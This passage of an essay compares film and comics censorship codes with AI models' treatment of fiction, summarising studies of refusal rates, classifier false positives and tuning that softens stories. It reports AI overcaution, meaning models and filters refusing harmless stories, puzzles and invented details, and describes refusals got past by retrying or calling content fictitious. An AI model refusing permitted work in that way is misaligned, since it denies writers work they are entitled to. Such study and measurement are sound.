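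Samuel Goldwyn, one of the richest independent producers, bought Lillian Hellman's Broadway hit *The Children's Hour* but could not use its famous title or keep its plot intact. In the play, two teachers are ruined when a pupil falsely accuses them of being lovers, and the code banned any hint of homosexuality. Hellman wrote the screenplay herself and changed the lie, so that the pupil accuses one teacher of sleeping with the other's fiancé. Goldwyn released the film in 1936 as *These Three*. Hellman always maintained that the play was about the power of a lie, and on that view it survived the change quite well. But the film left out one teacher's realisation that she does love her friend.

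### The people left off the screen

The "sex perversion" clause had the same effect on other adaptations. In Richard Brooks's novel *The Brick Foxhole*, a soldier beats a gay man to death. RKO filmed the book in 1947 as *Crossfire* and made the victim Jewish. The result was one of Hollywood's first serious films about antisemitism, but it no longer addressed violence against gay men.

Films could still hint that a character was gay. In *The Maltese Falcon* (1941), Peter Lorre plays Joel Cairo, a fussy crook with a scented calling card, and viewers who recognised the type could infer that he was gay. But such hints worked best with villains and figures of fun. The code made it very hard to show a gay man or a lesbian as a hero or as half of a happy couple, because filmmakers can't expect an audience to care about a love affair that they have to be able to deny is there.

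The clause against relationships between white and Black people, which lasted until 1956, also affected casting, although it never mentioned actors. Most films had a love story and nearly all the stars were white, so a Black actor, who could not play a white star's lover, had little chance of playing the lead opposite one.

Even parts written as Black women sometimes went to white actresses. In *Pinky* (1949), the heroine is a light-skinned Black nurse with a white fiancé, and Twentieth Century-Fox cast Jeanne Crain. Two years later MGM filmed *Show Boat*, in which Julie, a singer of mixed race, has a white husband. Lena Horne, who had sung as Julie in an earlier MGM film, lost the part to Ava Gardner. Both films had the seal, so Breen's office evidently allowed stories about interracial couples, but because the actresses were white, audiences never saw a Black woman in a white man's arms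 in them.

MGM cast two white actors, Paul Muni and Luise Rainer, as the Chinese farmer and his wife in *The Good Earth* (1937). It gave Rainer the part instead of Anna May Wong, the best-known Chinese American star of the time. People often blame the same clause, though it mentioned only Black and white people and so, as worded, did not rule Wong out. MGM may have read it more broadly, or may just have preferred an established dramatic star.

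Prejudice would have limited these careers even without a code. MGM usually gave Horne songs that stood apart from the plot, so that cinemas in the South could cut her out. By the time *Island in the Sun* came out in 1957, the studios had already dropped the racial ban, yet Harry Belafonte and Joan Fontaine, who play a couple drawn to each other, never kiss. The clause gave cautious studios a written reason for what many of them would have done anyway, and it stopped less cautious studios from doing otherwise.

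Among actresses, Mae West probably lost the most from the limits on sexually confident heroines. She wrote much of her own material, and it was about sex. Her last film for Paramount came out at the end of 1937. Audiences might have tired of her anyway, but Breen's office had spent four years cutting her jokes.

The comics code did not drive female characters out of comics. Crime-fighting heroines such as Phantom Lady and Blonde Phantom had mostly disappeared by the early 1950s, before the code. After the code, DC gave Superman's girlfriend, Lois Lane, her own title in 1958 and introduced Supergirl the following year because girls had asked for such a character. Both were milder than the earlier jungle queens.

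### Adults in the audience

Moore's *Illustrated, Incitive, and Indecent* cites media historian Shawna Kidman's estimate that about 70 million Americans read comics before the crash. The country had only about 60 million people under twenty, so at least 10 million readers must have been adults, and probably many more, since some children didn't read comics. The publisher of *Crime Does Not Pay* had advised boys in its advertising to show the comic to their fathers, who would love it. According to CBLDF, comics made up a quarter of the printed matter sent to military stores during the war.

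The code made no allowance for adult readers. Nyberg writes that comics received the seal only if they were suitable for the youngest readers. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, the end of the horror titles cut short an effort to broaden comics for adults. Publishers had been experimenting with horror and crime, though these were not the most grown-up subjects available. Nyberg adds that the code strengthened the belief that comics were for children, which would have made it harder for publishers to sell comics for adults.

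Girls and women may also have lost a lot. The number of romance titles fell by more than half, and those that remained were tamer. In *The History of the American Comic Book, Revised*, a review of Kidman's book on the industry, Guthertz asks why women gave up on comics in the 1950s, which nobody has yet explained well. Guthertz doubts that the decline of romance fully explains it, since women must have been reading other genres too.

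Film studios had similarly decided against rating films for different ages. Maltby argues that they therefore had to make each film suit an undifferentiated audience, in America and abroad. The British Board of Film Censors required married couples to sleep in single beds, so American adults saw them in single beds too. Those adults could still find franker stories in novels and on the stage, but people in small towns who depended on the local cinema had little access to Broadway plays.

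### Who came out ahead

The largest film studios gained most from the film code. They kept their cinemas until they lost the government's antitrust case in 1948, and Washington never set up a federal film censor. Hays could also present a cleaner product as a sign of a mature industry. Maltby compares the idea of "pure" entertainment to the pure meat that federal inspectors guaranteed. Independent cinema owners gained less from the code. They complained mainly about the terms on which they had to rent films, and arguments about morals drew attention away from those terms.

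In comics, the people who ran the association already published mild titles. Its president, John Goldwater, came from Archie; its vice-president came from DC, its secretary from Marvel and its treasurer from Harvey. None of them needed horror to stay in business, although Marvel had published a lot of it. Dell and the publisher of *Classics Illustrated* prospered outside the association because distributors trusted them without a seal.

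Kidman, who worked at DC before becoming an academic, thinks this was more than luck. She told Jenkins, in *Comic Books Incorporated*, that the code was "something of a smokescreen". Some of the big publishers had ties to distributors, and in a shrinking market the code gave those distributors a respectable reason to refuse small companies' comics and favour their own. Guthertz agrees and concludes that the large publishers used strict content standards to push out rivals that depended on a particular genre.

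The argument explains the result better than it explains the motive. By December 1954, twenty-eight of the thirty-one remaining publishers had joined, including many small ones that soon closed. The small publishers presumably hoped the seal would protect them. The big publishers were also frightened, and they could have wanted to calm the public and still been content to see EC go.

By July 1955, thirteen states had banned crime, horror or sex comics or restricted their sale to adults, but similar bills had failed in nine others and Congress had passed nothing. David Finn, who had done public relations for the publishers' earlier association, considered the outcome a victory and gave the publishers most of the credit. He thought they had solved their problem "without coming to grips with the basic social issues" and could go on selling much the same material.

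Murphy wrote most of the comics code with advice from clergymen and mothers, for an association that publishers controlled. Studio executives and Catholic advisers had decided the terms of the film code. Freelance artists and Black actors had no vote on either code. They and the smaller companies suffered much of the harm, though small companies would have struggled in the 1950s anyway. Marvel is the main exception, because it almost went under even though its founder was an officer of the association. The pattern is clearer for performers and the people they might have played, because the film code explicitly barred interracial couples and "sex perversion" from the screen, and the studios mostly complied for more than twenty-five years.

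## When models refuse to write fiction

Joseph Breen and Charles Murphy left letters and tallies recording what they rejected. AI companies publish much less about what their models refuse, so outside researchers send the models test requests, or study chats that users have agreed to share, and count the refusals. Few have looked at fiction specifically. The best-known test of stories, from 2023, measured a filter more than the models' own refusals.

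### The television-show audit

The Hollywood writers' strike of 2023 was partly about AI, and researchers at three American institutions began asking ChatGPT for television scripts to see how well it could write them. It often refused, citing OpenAI's content rules. Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues then measured the problem on a large scale in *Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails* (2024), the paper on PG-rated scripts mentioned earlier.

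The researchers took the first seasons of 100 popular shows, 1,392 episodes in total, and collected up to three synopses of each episode, ranging from a single sentence to a scene-by-scene summary. They replaced most of the characters' names with labels such as "Character A" so that the models could not just recall the show. They then had GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, and the newer GPT-4 write a script from each synopsis. Finally, they ran these scripts and, for comparison, 81 real scripts from the same shows through OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a classifier that scores text for violence, sex, hate, harassment and self-harm.

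The classifier flagged 18.6 per cent of the GPT-3.5 scripts, 17.2 per cent of the GPT-4 scripts and 69 per cent of the real ones. Among the real scripts, it flagged half of those rated TV-PG, which warns only that a show may not suit younger children, and 71 per cent of those rated TV-14. OpenAI allowed anyone aged 13 or over to use ChatGPT. The classifier flagged violence far more often than anything else.

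GPT-3.5 scripts were flagged most often for *Luke Cage*, *Daredevil*, *Gotham*, *Game of Thrones* and *Arrow*, with more than 45 per cent of each show's scripts flagged. Four of the five are superhero shows, a genre that had little trouble with the Comics Code, but the classifier scored only how violent the text was.

Mahomed and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT would block much of what mainstream television shows, but their results only partly support this. The real scripts averaged 11,728 words, about twenty times the length of the generated scripts in a trial run, so they contained far more text that the classifier could flag. At the time, ChatGPT also displayed some flagged text with a warning and hid the rest. The classifier's output shows only whether a text was flagged, so the researchers could not tell how many scripts ChatGPT would have hidden.

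The figure for GPT-4 may also understate censorship, because some of the outputs counted as scripts were refusals, such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot fulfill this request." The classifier probably didn't flag these, since they contain no violence.

### Refusals in real chats

In *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026) studied which stories people ask for when researchers don't choose them. They used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their chats. With another model's help, they picked out 275,635 requests for stories in English, although a manual check suggested that about a fifth were not story requests. The chats involved an older generation of models, from GPT-3.5 to o1-mini.

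Those models refused about 23 per cent of explicit requests (sexual, fetish or body-humour material) and 1.9 per cent of the others. Explicit requests made up 43.5 per cent of the total. That share is probably unusually high, because the free service may have attracted people who wanted to hide their requests. If the two refusal rates hold for the whole collection, about nine in ten refusals were of explicit requests.

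The 1.9 per cent is the best available figure for ordinary fiction, and it is low. *Beyond Compliance* (2026), a study of writers' reactions to refusals, also assumes that models generally accept everyday writing requests. It used a chatbot set up to turn down such requests.

Some of the refusals in the chat logs depended partly on luck. Users who sent the same sensitive prompt again after a refusal got past it about 36 per cent of the time. Among users who tried both ways, repeating the prompt in a new conversation worked 28 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent in the original conversation. Deshmukh and colleagues found this by linking related prompts across conversations, which most studies of chat logs do not do.

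### Monitoring in 2025

Two of the researchers behind the television audit later tracked refusals over time. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on subjects from policing to religion and asked models every two weeks to repeat them. Between July and September 2025, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9 per cent of the pages and GPT-5 refused 1.2 per cent. OpenAI's moderation endpoint, by then a newer version, flagged 2.4 per cent.

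Encyclopedia articles are much tamer than most crime novels, so these rates can't be applied to fiction. The endpoint still flagged descriptions of police dramas and summaries of violent films. Violence accounted for 81.5 per cent of its flags, although OpenAI, in its account of the tool, treats neutral descriptions of violence in context as acceptable.

The drop in refusals from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 fits OpenAI's move away from flat refusals, but much of it may have little to do with content. Text length was the stated reason for 69.8 per cent of GPT-4.1's refusals and 5.2 per cent of GPT-5's. Excluding those, the refusal rates are about 1.2 per cent for GPT-4.1 and 1.1 per cent for GPT-5. The stated reason was not always believable, since GPT-4.1 refused one article as too long but repeated longer ones more than 380 times. Even so, the figures are weak evidence that OpenAI relaxed its limits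 on subject matter. They also exclude replies that altered or dropped part of the text without openly refusing, which Dai and colleagues found increasingly common in newer models such as GPT-5.

### Refusals of stories in 2026

*The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (Koenitz, Barbara and Eladhari, October 2026) provides the most direct recent evidence on fiction. It tested models on design work for interactive stories, whose plots the audience can influence. The tasks included writing dialogue, inventing characters, devising puzzles and drawing maps.

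Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, refused four of the more than forty text prompts. Two asked for puzzles, one for a system of game rules and one for a continuation of a partly designed story. Anthropic's filter classified all four as "violative cyber content", and several further attempts got the same result. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for an escape from a mental hospital. Koenitz and colleagues considered all five requests harmless. Across the benchmark, they got past some refusals by trying again and others by adding that the content was fictitious.

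Some models also refused to make things up. When asked about a game character's childhood fear of bananas, one replied that it knew of no such game and did not "want to invent details". The researchers solved this by telling the models to act as a narrative designer inventing content. Developers train models not to state made-up facts, and that training presumably affected how they handled fiction too. Breen's many objections to scripts offer no parallel, because he never objected to a story being invented.

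The filter that stopped Fable 5 was also unrelated to storytelling. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes new classifiers that cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model, and work on building rival AI systems. It also reports "very low rates of over-refusal" on users' wellbeing, bias and subjects covered by the company's usage policy. The card has no section on fiction, and even if the model itself rarely over-refuses, the classifiers around it could still block harmless requests.

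Puzzles seem especially likely to trigger these filters. *EnigmaForge* (2026) tested whether models could solve puzzles hidden in stories. A filter blocked Fable 5 on 206 of 600 attempts, its successor, Fable 5.1, on 585, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on none. Fable 5.1 scored at least 0.91 out of 1 on the few puzzles that reached it, so the filter obscured the model's ability. The story form does not seem to have been the trigger, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 refused all 120 puzzles stated formally but accepted some of those told in prose.

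Anthropic had said that Fable 5.1's safeguards would produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch. That could be true of users' requests in general, but on these puzzles they produced more. The test also involved reading stories rather than writing them, so the 585 blocks are weak evidence of how often a novelist would be blocked.

### Overrefusal benchmarks

Other researchers measure overrefusal with collections of harmless requests that look dangerous. In August 2026, Jordan tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on ten such public collections, some of which also contained harmful requests (*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*). The models refused between 0.4 and 2.8 per cent of the prompts in XSTest, an early set of 250 harmless prompts, and between 15.2 and 45.2 per cent of those in FalseReject, a newer and harder set.

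The same models can therefore show almost no overrefusal on one benchmark and a lot on another. Developers have had years to train their models on problems like those in XSTest, while newer benchmarks concentrate on requests that models still wrongly refuse. Neither kind measures how often models overrefuse in everyday use, and nobody designed these benchmarks to test fiction.

Jordan also recorded what stopped each request. A classifier blocked Opus 5 on 794 prompts, and the model itself refused another 790. Of the prompts the classifier blocked, 517 were labeled harmless, and retraining the model would not prevent those mistakes.

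### Has refusal of fiction fallen?

Models probably refuse ordinary stories less often than they did in 2023, but the evidence is indirect. Nobody seems to have repeated the television audit on current models. Its figures of 17 to 19 per cent count classifier flags, so comparing them with a later refusal rate wouldn't show whether refusals have fallen.

The evidence that refusals have fallen is partial. OpenAI loosened its policy on crime in 2025 and began training models to give partial answers instead of refusing. Current models hardly ever refuse the prompts in the older benchmarks. In the interactive-story tests, most models completed most of the tasks, and Fable 5 ranked second overall despite its four refusals.

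It is harder to judge whether refusals of sexual fiction have changed. Older models refused 23 per cent of these requests in the chat logs, but there seems to be no comparable count for the models of 2026. Classifiers meant to stop hacking and biological weapons now also block some harmless stories. Writers of domestic comedy will probably get fewer refusals than in 2023, but writers of puzzle games who use Fable 5 may get more.

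### Why most refusals can be mistakes

A model that rarely makes mistakes can still refuse more legitimate requests than dangerous ones if dangerous requests are rare enough. The following numbers are invented to show how this works.

Suppose a model receives 10,000 requests for fiction, and 100 of them are harmful, such as requests for working poison instructions disguised as a story. The model refuses 90 of the harmful requests and wrongly refuses 2 per cent of the 9,900 legitimate ones, or 198. Of its 288 refusals, 69 per cent are of legitimate requests, even though it accepts 98 per cent of those requests.

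In general,

legitimate share of refusals = *e*(1 − *h*) / [*e*(1 − *h*) + *rh*],

where *h* is the share of requests that are harmful, *r* is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and *e* is the share of legitimate requests that it refuses by mistake. The table keeps *r* at 90 per cent and changes the other two.

| Invented case, per 10,000 requests | Harmful requests refused | Legitimate requests refused | Legitimate share of refusals |
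|---|---|---|---|
| 1% harmful, 2% error rate | 90 | 198 | 69% |
| 1% harmful, 0.2% error rate | 90 | 20 | 18% |
| 20% harmful, 2% error rate | 1,800 | 160 | 8% |

When 1 per cent of requests are harmful, mistaken refusals outnumber correct ones once the error rate passes about 0.9 per cent. The refusal rate for non-explicit stories in the chat logs is higher, at 1.9 per cent, but nobody knows how many of the refused requests were harmful.

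The share of refusals in the logs that affected legitimate writers depends on which requests count as legitimate. It is only about a tenth if a model should refuse every explicit request, but it is a majority if most of the explicit requests were acceptable adult fiction.

### What the tests can miss

Koenitz and colleagues sent their prompts through an API, which lets a program send requests directly to a model, and recorded the four blocked prompts as refusals. Anthropic tells users that its next most capable model may instead answer most queries blocked on Fable 5, so a novelist using the company's own service might have received the puzzle from a different Claude model.

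Evaluators have handled this substitution differently. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the testing firm Artificial Analysis included the substitute's answers in Fable 5's scores. Another firm, Vals AI, published two sets of scores, one that included those answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Artificial Analysis saw a substitution on roughly 8 per cent of its tasks, mostly science questions. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes an early figure from Anthropic that more than 95 per cent of sessions involved no substitution. Neither figure is specific to fiction.

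Tests that send one request at a time can also miss the effect of a long conversation. *The Violation State* (2026) reports that after a chatbot had refused one request, it refused 116 of 120 requests for harmless pictures in the same conversation, including every request for a picture of a coffee cup. It refused none of 40 in fresh conversations. The chatbot fulfilled requests for computer code in both cases, so the effect may not extend to prose, but a novelist who spends weeks in one conversation has reason to check.

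Models also change without notice. Dai and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20 to 60 per cent in two weeks of August 2025, with no announcement from OpenAI. Refusals vary by chance too. GPT-4.1 had never refused their page on anti-abortion movements, but when they submitted it another hundred times, it refused 75 times. A benchmark that runs each prompt once may therefore record a refusal that the next user would not get, or miss one that most users would.

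Counting refusals takes some judgement. When Jordan searched for stock refusal phrases at the start of replies, GPT-5 mini appeared to refuse 32.8 per cent of all prompts, including harmful ones. Classifying the full replies with two other models gave a figure of 20.9 per cent, because GPT-5 mini often began with a refusal and then answered anyway. The phrase search undercounted refusals by Opus 5, which tended to begin them more conversationally.

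Researchers don't choose the prompts in real chats, but these chats are biased in another way, because users learn what a model will refuse and may stop asking for it. Studios did much the same with Breen once films needed a seal. A falling refusal rate could mean that a company has relaxed its rules or that writers have given up on certain stories.

Researchers and companies also disagree about which refusals are mistakes. Mahomed and colleagues judged OpenAI's classifier against television ratings, which reflect what American broadcasters think is suitable for each age. OpenAI had no obligation to adopt that standard, and a company can reasonably be more cautious with a chatbot than a broadcaster is with a late-night drama. Anthropic also knowingly blocks some harmless requests. When it announced Fable 5.1, it said its cybersecurity classifiers would continue to stop "some benign or borderline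 uses" while it worked on making them more accurate. A blocked puzzle may therefore be a false positive that Anthropic expected and decided to accept.

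## When models write the story but soften it

A model that agrees to write a story may still not write the one the user wanted. In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) asked five models for short stories based on more than 10,000 premises and got only 24 refusals in over 51,000 attempts. But the models' stories spelled out morals more often and tied up their plots more neatly than stories by human authors.

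### Why softening is hard to see

No stock phrase identifies a softened story, and any single softening can be a reasonable choice, since plenty of human authors have let a swindler repent. The pattern is visible only when someone compares many texts with a baseline, such as the wording a model started from or the stories people wrote from the same premise.

Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025), in *What's Taboo for You?*, could compare a model's wording with the original. They collected 23,347 sentences from the web containing slang, slurs or other sensitive expressions, and asked OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase each one three times, with no instructions about tone. The model refused only 232 of the 70,041 requests, about one in 300. People with a background in linguistics then rated a sample of originals and paraphrases on a four-step scale from polite to taboo, without knowing which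 was which. On average, the paraphrases of taboo sentences were 1.7 steps milder and those of insulting sentences 0.87 steps milder. In one case the model replaced a homophobic slur with "individual".

Some of this drift was inevitable, because a sentence at the top of the scale can only move down. But polite sentences, which could only move up, rose by just 0.16 steps. The sentences didn't come from fiction, and many users would be glad to lose the slur. But a novelist writing a bigot's dialogue probably wants to keep it, and might not notice the change without comparing the two versions.

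Even when a model announces a substitution, the user may not learn why. Dai and colleagues asked a model to repeat Wikipedia's article on the "Weinstein effect", which lists people accused of sexual harassment or assault. The model declined and offered a "neutral overview" without explaining what was biased about the article.

### Villains who lose their cunning

Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, tested whether models can play wicked characters. Their benchmark, Moral RolePlay, has 800 characters from books, 200 at each of four moral levels. The researchers told each model that it was an expert actor, gave it a character's profile and a scene, and had it continue in character. Other language models then looked for places where the performance did not fit the character and rated each fault from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The score was

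*S* = 5 − 0.5*D* − 0.1*D*ₘ + 0.15*T*,

where *D* is the sum of the fault ratings, *D*ₘ is the worst single fault and *T* is the number of times the character speaks. The last term makes up for the extra chances of error in a long scene. For example, a character who speaks ten times and has two faults rated 4 scores 5 − 4 − 0.4 + 1.5, or 2.1.

| Level | Kind of character | Average score |
|---|---|---|
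| 1 | Moral paragons, such as Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables* | 3.21 |
| 2 | Flawed but good people | 3.14 |
| 3 | Egoists, who put their own interests first | 2.71 |
| 4 | Villains, such as the cruel boy king Joffrey Baratheon | 2.62 |

Scores drop most between flawed but good characters and egoists. Villains score only slightly lower than egoists, so the models seem to have more trouble going from goodness to selfishness than from selfishness to malice. A shortage of examples doesn't explain this well, because egoists made up 27.5 per cent of the larger collection from which the researchers drew their test, more than the paragons, while villains made up only 2.6 per cent.

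The villains whose profiles called them hypocritical, deceitful or selfish lost the most marks. In one fantasy scene, a scheming queen named Maeve tries to get into the tower of Erawan, a paranoid king. In the original, she tries to seduce him. GLM-4.6, the best model at playing villains, wrote a tense battle of wits. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match in which Maeve called Erawan an "arrogant fool" and he threatened to send her back in pieces. Claude's Maeve is hardly gentler than the original, but she is ruder and much less clever, and a reader would find her less dangerous.

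Yi and colleagues suspect that safety tuning is the cause, because developers train models to be honest and helpful, and a convincing villain is often neither. They point out that Anthropic's Claude models, which have a reputation for strict safety tuning, did badly for their overall ability. Claude Opus 4.1 came sixteenth of eighteen at playing villains. However, the two models below it were DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max, from Chinese companies without that reputation. Grok 4, which xAI has marketed as less restricted than its rivals, lost 0.56 points between the second and third levels, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 0.48. The researchers did not measure how much safety tuning any model had received.

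The results for individual traits are also mixed. Villains with "loyal" in their profiles lost more marks than those with "cruel", although there were only 23 "loyal" villains. The judges were also language models, and a model that writes cunning badly may not recognise it reliably. Scores probably do fall as characters go from good to bad, since this happened in nearly every model and with two wordings of the prompt, but the evidence that safety tuning caused it is weak.

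### The town festival

In *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini almost no direction. They asked it for a "1500 word potential American story" and repeated the request for other nationalities, such as Norwegian and Angolan. They collected 50 stories for each of 236 countries and territories, or 11,800 in all.

In one recurring plot, the main character lives in a small town or returns to one from the city, and finds that people have lost touch with their traditions or that a developer threatens the old buildings. The character organises a community event, the town revives, and nobody has to change very much. In a story for Ghana, a festival brings back the old dances that young people, absorbed in their smartphones, have forgotten. Twenty of the 50 Norwegian stories were titled "The Whispering Pines", and 14 of the American ones "The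 Last Train Home". Rettberg and Wigers point out that Norway's best-known folktales have nearly the opposite plot. The hero, Askeladden, leaves home, outwits his opponents, wins the princess and half the kingdom, and never thinks of going back.

The stories also played down war. The words "attack", "gun" and "kill" do not appear in the Palestinian stories. In one of them, soldiers force villagers into a refugee camp, where the villagers paint murals and hold vigils until a peace agreement lets them go home. The opponents in the Israeli stories include masked vandals who try to destroy a peace mural and developers who want to build hotels on an olive grove. In a harsher Palestinian story, soldiers with raised batons set upon a group of boys, and the conflict is still going on at the end.

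Rettberg and Wigers concluded that this blandness probably comes from both deliberate censorship and the nature of the model. Developers often remove violent web pages before a model's initial training, so some material may be missing before safety tuning starts. The model may also have learned the plot from people who were already overusing it. The American stories closely resemble Hallmark Channel films, but with almost no romance. A *New York Times* analysis of 424 Hallmark films found that the heroine returns to her small home town in 40 per cent of them.

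The study covers one small model and one very short prompt. Rettberg and Wigers read the American, Norwegian, Palestinian and Israeli stories closely and sampled stories from many other countries, so the claim about a single worldwide plot is based partly on samples and word counts.

### Stated lessons and settled endings

*StoryScope* has a firmer basis for comparison. Russell and colleagues took 10,272 published short stories and had a model work out a premise for each. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 each wrote a new story from every premise. Gemini 3 Flash then answered the same 304 questions about each story, such as whether the narrator comments on the theme. Its answers agreed well with human readers' on a sample of 240.

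| Feature | Human authors | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Narrator comments on the theme | 52% | 77% |
| How openly the story states its themes or morals (1 to 5) | 3.28 | 3.94 |
| The protagonist's own choice resolves the plot | 46% | 69% |
| The resolution is inner understanding or acceptance | 27% | 47% |
| No subplots | 57% | 79% |
| The protagonist's choices are morally ambiguous | 59% | 38% |

In a typical case, a model's story about a grieving character ends with the narrator stating what the character has learned. Human authors were more willing to leave an ending ambiguous, and used more flashbacks and loose ends. The difference is one of degree, since about half of the narrators in the human authors' stories also commented on the theme.

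The models did not avoid grim material. Gemini wrote the tidiest endings of the five but also the bleakest settings, with 88 per cent of its stories marked as bleak and oppressive. Claude's stories were more restrained, and their events escalated the least.

The comparison is hard on the models because an editor had accepted every human story, and amateur writers might moralise as much as the models do. The instructions for writing the premises also asked for each story's "thematic direction", which could have encouraged the models to state the theme outright. But the premises were specific, the stories averaged nearly 5,000 words, and the five models resembled one another far more than they resembled the human authors. Companies in two countries with different content policies built the models, so no single company's policy can be the whole explanation.

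### The same model before and after tuning

All these studies looked at finished models. To find out what tuning does, researchers need to compare a model with its own earlier versions. *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this with OLMo, an open-weight model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes versions from different stages of training. The base model has learned only to continue text. The next version has also trained on example answers, the third on preferences between pairs of answers, and the last on tasks whose answers a program can check.

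The researchers gave each version the openings of 3,023 short stories from *The New Yorker*, along with stories from two smaller collections, and compared its continuations with what the authors had written. A classifier labelled the main emotion in each sentence. The approximate figures for the *New Yorker* stories were:

| Share of sentences | Base model | Human authors | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
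| Conflict | 47% | 20% | 7.5% |
| Surprise or curiosity | 33% | 21% | 13% |
| Neutral | 13% | 29% | 45% |

Tuning made this model's fiction much calmer, but sadness and warmth changed little after the first stage. Topics also shifted more evenly, with fewer of the sudden turns that human authors use.

Li and colleagues considered whether tuning was just good editing that toned down the base model's excesses. They rejected the idea, partly because they thought the final model's emotions were further from the human level than the base model's. The figures in the table do not support that. Conflict was about 27 points above the human level in the base model and about 12 points below it in the final one. For neutral sentences, the two models were roughly equally far from the human level. In prose style, though, the final model was further from the *New Yorker* authors than the base model was.

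The researchers also compared the base and tuned versions of three other models, from Alibaba, Meta and Google. Conflict, surprise and curiosity together accounted for 55 to 68 per cent of the base models' sentences and 33 to 39 per cent of the tuned models', compared with 41 per cent in the human continuations of the *New Yorker* stories. So the calming effect seems general, but OLMo's very low level of conflict may be unusual.

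These results don't isolate the effect of safety tuning, because each training stage taught OLMo many things at once and Li and colleagues did not test which examples reduced the conflict. They acknowledge this and suggest several possible causes, including people's preference for conventional writing and training examples that read more like office prose than fiction.

### What else could cause it

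Average readers' tastes may explain much of this softening, because preference training rewards answers that people tend to choose. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) ran a small test in which people judged poems by Meta's Llama 3.1 base model and two tuned versions of it. On all four topics, the base model wrote the most original poem and a tuned version wrote the most pleasant one. The judges' overall preferences correlated somewhat with pleasantness (0.34) and hardly at all with originality (−0.08). The poems were four lines long and about subjects such as coffee and smartphones, so safety rules can have had little effect on the judging.

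*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes a related bias. When two answers are equally correct, people tend to prefer the one an untuned model would have been more likely to produce, which is usually the more conventional one. More data from the same people would not remove this bias. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work that traced the loss of variety to preference training and found that training on example answers preserved variety.

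The best hint that safety plays a part comes from *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026), which collected 20,000 stories from four models, using prompts as simple as "Write a story". Just over half the stories had a lighthouse, and a quarter had a character called Elias. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in the data used to tune OLMo contained any of the eleven words that the models used most, but such stories were more common in the later stages of tuning. Many of the other stories were fan fiction about copyrighted characters, or had crude jokes or adult content, which OLMo seldom produces. A story about a lonely lighthouse keeper is unlikely to offend anyone, and Hamilton and Mimno suggest that tuning may have taught the models to favour the safest examples they saw. They left testing this idea for later research.

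Honesty training could also produce lectures and obvious villains, even if nobody was trying to limit fiction. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) trains a book-writing model from a base model because companies train assistants to answer directly, clear up ambiguity and avoid misleading the user. A novelist often needs to do the opposite. This explanation fits the results for deceitful villains and talkative narrators particularly well, but the paper gives it as a reason for choosing a base model and does not measure the effect on stories.

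One small experiment counts against the idea that models soften stories simply for safety. Li, Qu and Chang (2026), in *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?*, held 24 writing sessions with Google's Gemini 3 Flash on topics that ranged from serial killers to making breakfast. In each session they proposed, among other things, a hero who learns that lying was the only way to save the day. The model added unrequested moral commentary in a quarter of the sessions and toned down the language in about a fifth. The commentary appeared in five of the twelve sessions on harmless topics but only one of the twelve on sensitive ones, the opposite of what we would expect if caution were the cause. The researchers suggest that the model kept its replies on dark subjects short and so had less room for commentary. With so few sessions and only moderate agreement between the raters, the result could easily change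 in a larger study.

### Prompts, settings and the age of the models

In *The AI-Fiction Paradox*, the literary scholar Katherine Elkins (2026) objects that many studies test how people set up and prompt a model more than what it can write. Her own group had earlier trained GPT-2 and GPT-3 on the work of individual authors, adjusted how freely the models chose words, and written with them interactively. The results included distinctive voices, surprising jokes and sexual innuendo. Many recent studies instead use ordinary chat services, default settings and generic prompts. Her group's first results from a study of whole novels suggest that one model can write very different fiction depending on how people prompt it, access it and work with it.

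This is a serious objection to the 11,800-story study, whose prompt gave the model only a nationality. It is weaker against *StoryScope*, where each premise described a particular story, and weaker still against Moral RolePlay, where the model was given the villain's character traits. Better prompts may not help much. Elkins cites a study in which expert prompting changed the conventions a model's stories followed but did not reliably make their plots seem more varied.

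Elkins also treats safety training as one of several "hypotheses rather than established explanations" for bland fiction. Her main explanation is about planning. In a good plot, each turn surprises the reader but seems inevitable afterwards, so the author has to prepare for it early. A model normally writes a story from beginning to end in one pass, without drafting several complete plots and choosing the best. That would help explain the missing subplots and flashbacks, but not why a narrator states the lesson, since that takes no planning.

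A model's age matters too, but probably not enough to account for the pattern. GPT-4o-mini came out in 2024, and a newer model might rely less on plots in which characters go home for a festival. But the five *StoryScope* models were current in early 2026, and all five still moralised more than human authors on average, so one outdated model is unlikely to be the cause.

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that isolates the effect of safety tuning on fiction. Such an experiment would tune two copies of one base model in the same way, except that only one would get the safety examples. Both would then write stories from the same detailed premises, and readers would judge them without knowing which model wrote which. When OpenAI's researchers tested safe completions, they compared two models that differed only in their safety training, but they did not look at stories. On present evidence,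 tuning as a whole makes models' fiction calmer and more conventional. Safety tuning may be responsible for some of that, but nobody can say how much.

### How close this is to compensating moral values

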